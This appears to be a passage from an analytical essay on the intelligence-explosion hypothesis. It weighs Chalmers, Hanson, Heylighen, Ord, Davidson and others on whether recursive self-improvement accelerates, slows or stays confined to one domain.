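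Chalmers was somewhat disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries concentrated on the proportionality thesis, because he thought the success of his argument might depend largely on it. He also thought that speed and numbers could produce a similar result even if intelligence stopped rising. A system that could do in one second what hundreds of brilliant scientists did in five years on the Manhattan Project would be far beyond people in practice.

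Chalmers was more cautious about actual programs. When Schmidhuber wrote that his Gödel machines were well on the way to an intelligence explosion, Chalmers replied that their implementation lagged far behind the theory.

His reply also includes a parody that a teacher suggested to him. If people could train a "superteacher", better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10% better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain probably limits the process.

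The parody fits agents with a frozen base model fairly well. Each generation of agents can pass on better tools and notes, as teachers pass on better lessons, but the next generation runs on the same model. A defender of Good's argument would answer that AI developers can replace the model, which teachers can't do with their pupils' brains.

### Contact with the world and accumulated knowledge

Other critics doubt that a system can become generally intelligent by working on itself. According to Chalmers, the cybernetics researcher Francis Heylighen objected that AI might lack embodiment, the connection to a physical environment that human intelligence depends on. Heylighen also suggested that a shortage of values, which develop through life in a rich environment, could make intelligence approach a limit gradually instead of exploding.

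Chalmers replied that developers could give an AI system a robotic body and the company of other intelligent systems, or simulate its surroundings in detail. This answers the claim that AI can't have such contact, but Chalmers concedes that AI needs it. AlphaZero could improve in isolation because the rules of chess fully define the game. Language models that check their own answers have no comparable rules to guarantee that the checks are right, and in *R-Zero* the accepted answers became less accurate over three rounds.

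Contact with the physical world also takes time. Ord shows that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the time each cycle takes falls rapidly towards zero. A system that has to wait for a robot to move or a factory to finish a chip can't meet that condition. It might still grow faster than exponentially, since Ord identifies a class of growth that does so while staying finite at every date.

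Hanson thinks, as he did in his debates with Yudkowsky, that broad capability comes mostly from accumulated content. In his commentary on Chalmers, he argues that society as a whole would eventually reach very high levels of intelligence without any self-improving machine, because IQ scores have been rising by about three points per decade and culture keeps developing. Chalmers replied that this would take far too long, since even 300 years of rising IQ scores would add only 90 points.

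A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on Foom*, a LessWrong retrospective on their debate, recalled that Hanson's model implied deep learning couldn't work, because he expected each skill to need its own engineering. Language models are evidence against that expectation, but not against the importance of content, since they learned from human writing.

The systems in the table mostly fit Hanson's view of content. Eurisko's breadth came from the people who described each subject to it, and the coding agents' breadth came from the text their base models were trained on, so both had it before their loops started. This is the best general explanation of why the loops stayed narrow, but it applies less to a loop that can collect new knowledge.

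### Recent reassessments

Recent philosophical work has moved towards more moderate claims. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* considers the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change the capabilities of language models and similar systems enough to matter for safety.

*Rebooting the Singularity*, co-written by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, answers the recent critics with philosophical and empirical arguments and concludes that the singularity hypothesis deserves to be taken more seriously. It defines the singularity as a period of rapid technological progress after AI systems become able to contribute to AI research. This makes its hypothesis much weaker than the one Thorstad rejects. If progress were rapid for several years and then slowed, Thorstad could be right about the long run and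 Davidson about the near future.

Both papers are about systems that already have broad abilities. Such a system might stay broad while it improved quickly, so its development wouldn't test whether a narrow ability can spread to other domains.

### Possible, usual or permanent

One good example is enough to show that confinement is *possible*. AlphaZero is one if a fixed improver counts. If it doesn't, the 2021 optimizers are the closest, and an experiment with fixed trainers would strengthen the case. Cunningham and colleagues' model also allows for confinement, so the idea is at least consistent. The possibility is therefore well supported for H, a system's own abilities. It is less well supported for H′, because few experiments have tested what self-improving systems can build outside their own field.

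These systems aren't a fair sample for judging whether self-improvement usually stays confined to one domain. Researchers chose games, image classifiers and programming tasks because a computer can score the results, and they often gave the system inputs and outputs that suited nothing else. Several of the self-improvement loops also stalled or never closed. The cases are good evidence that self-improvement usually runs into a structural obstacle early, but too few of them show sustained self-amplification to establish what usually happens after that.

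Predicting that confinement will hold in future systems requires identifying a cause that will still operate in them. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* instead argues by broad induction that no recursive process in the Earth's history has ever escaped all limits, because otherwise the planet would not exist in its present form. The essay acknowledges that AI could be the first exception. The induction is also weaker than it looks, because people could make it only if no such process had already destroyed them.

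Yudkowsky instead argues that past failures can be a good reason to doubt that the next system will succeed without being a good reason to doubt that any later system will. He uses Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after n failures, if nothing else is known. After 20 failures, for example, that chance is less than 5%, but the chance of at least one success in the next 20 attempts is 20/41, or about 49%. The rule treats all attempts as alike, although later systems are more capable than earlier ones.

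Some of the causes that confined past self-improvement to one capacity are likely to last longer than others. Developers chose to freeze base models and to give AlphaZero's networks one game each, and they can choose otherwise. Anthropic and other companies already use their models to help build the next ones, so the model in that loop is no longer frozen. Scarce ideas, slow experiments and the need for outside knowledge are harder to remove. But they would slow a general loop as well as a narrow one, so they are better reasons to expect growth to be limited than to expect it to stay in one capacity.
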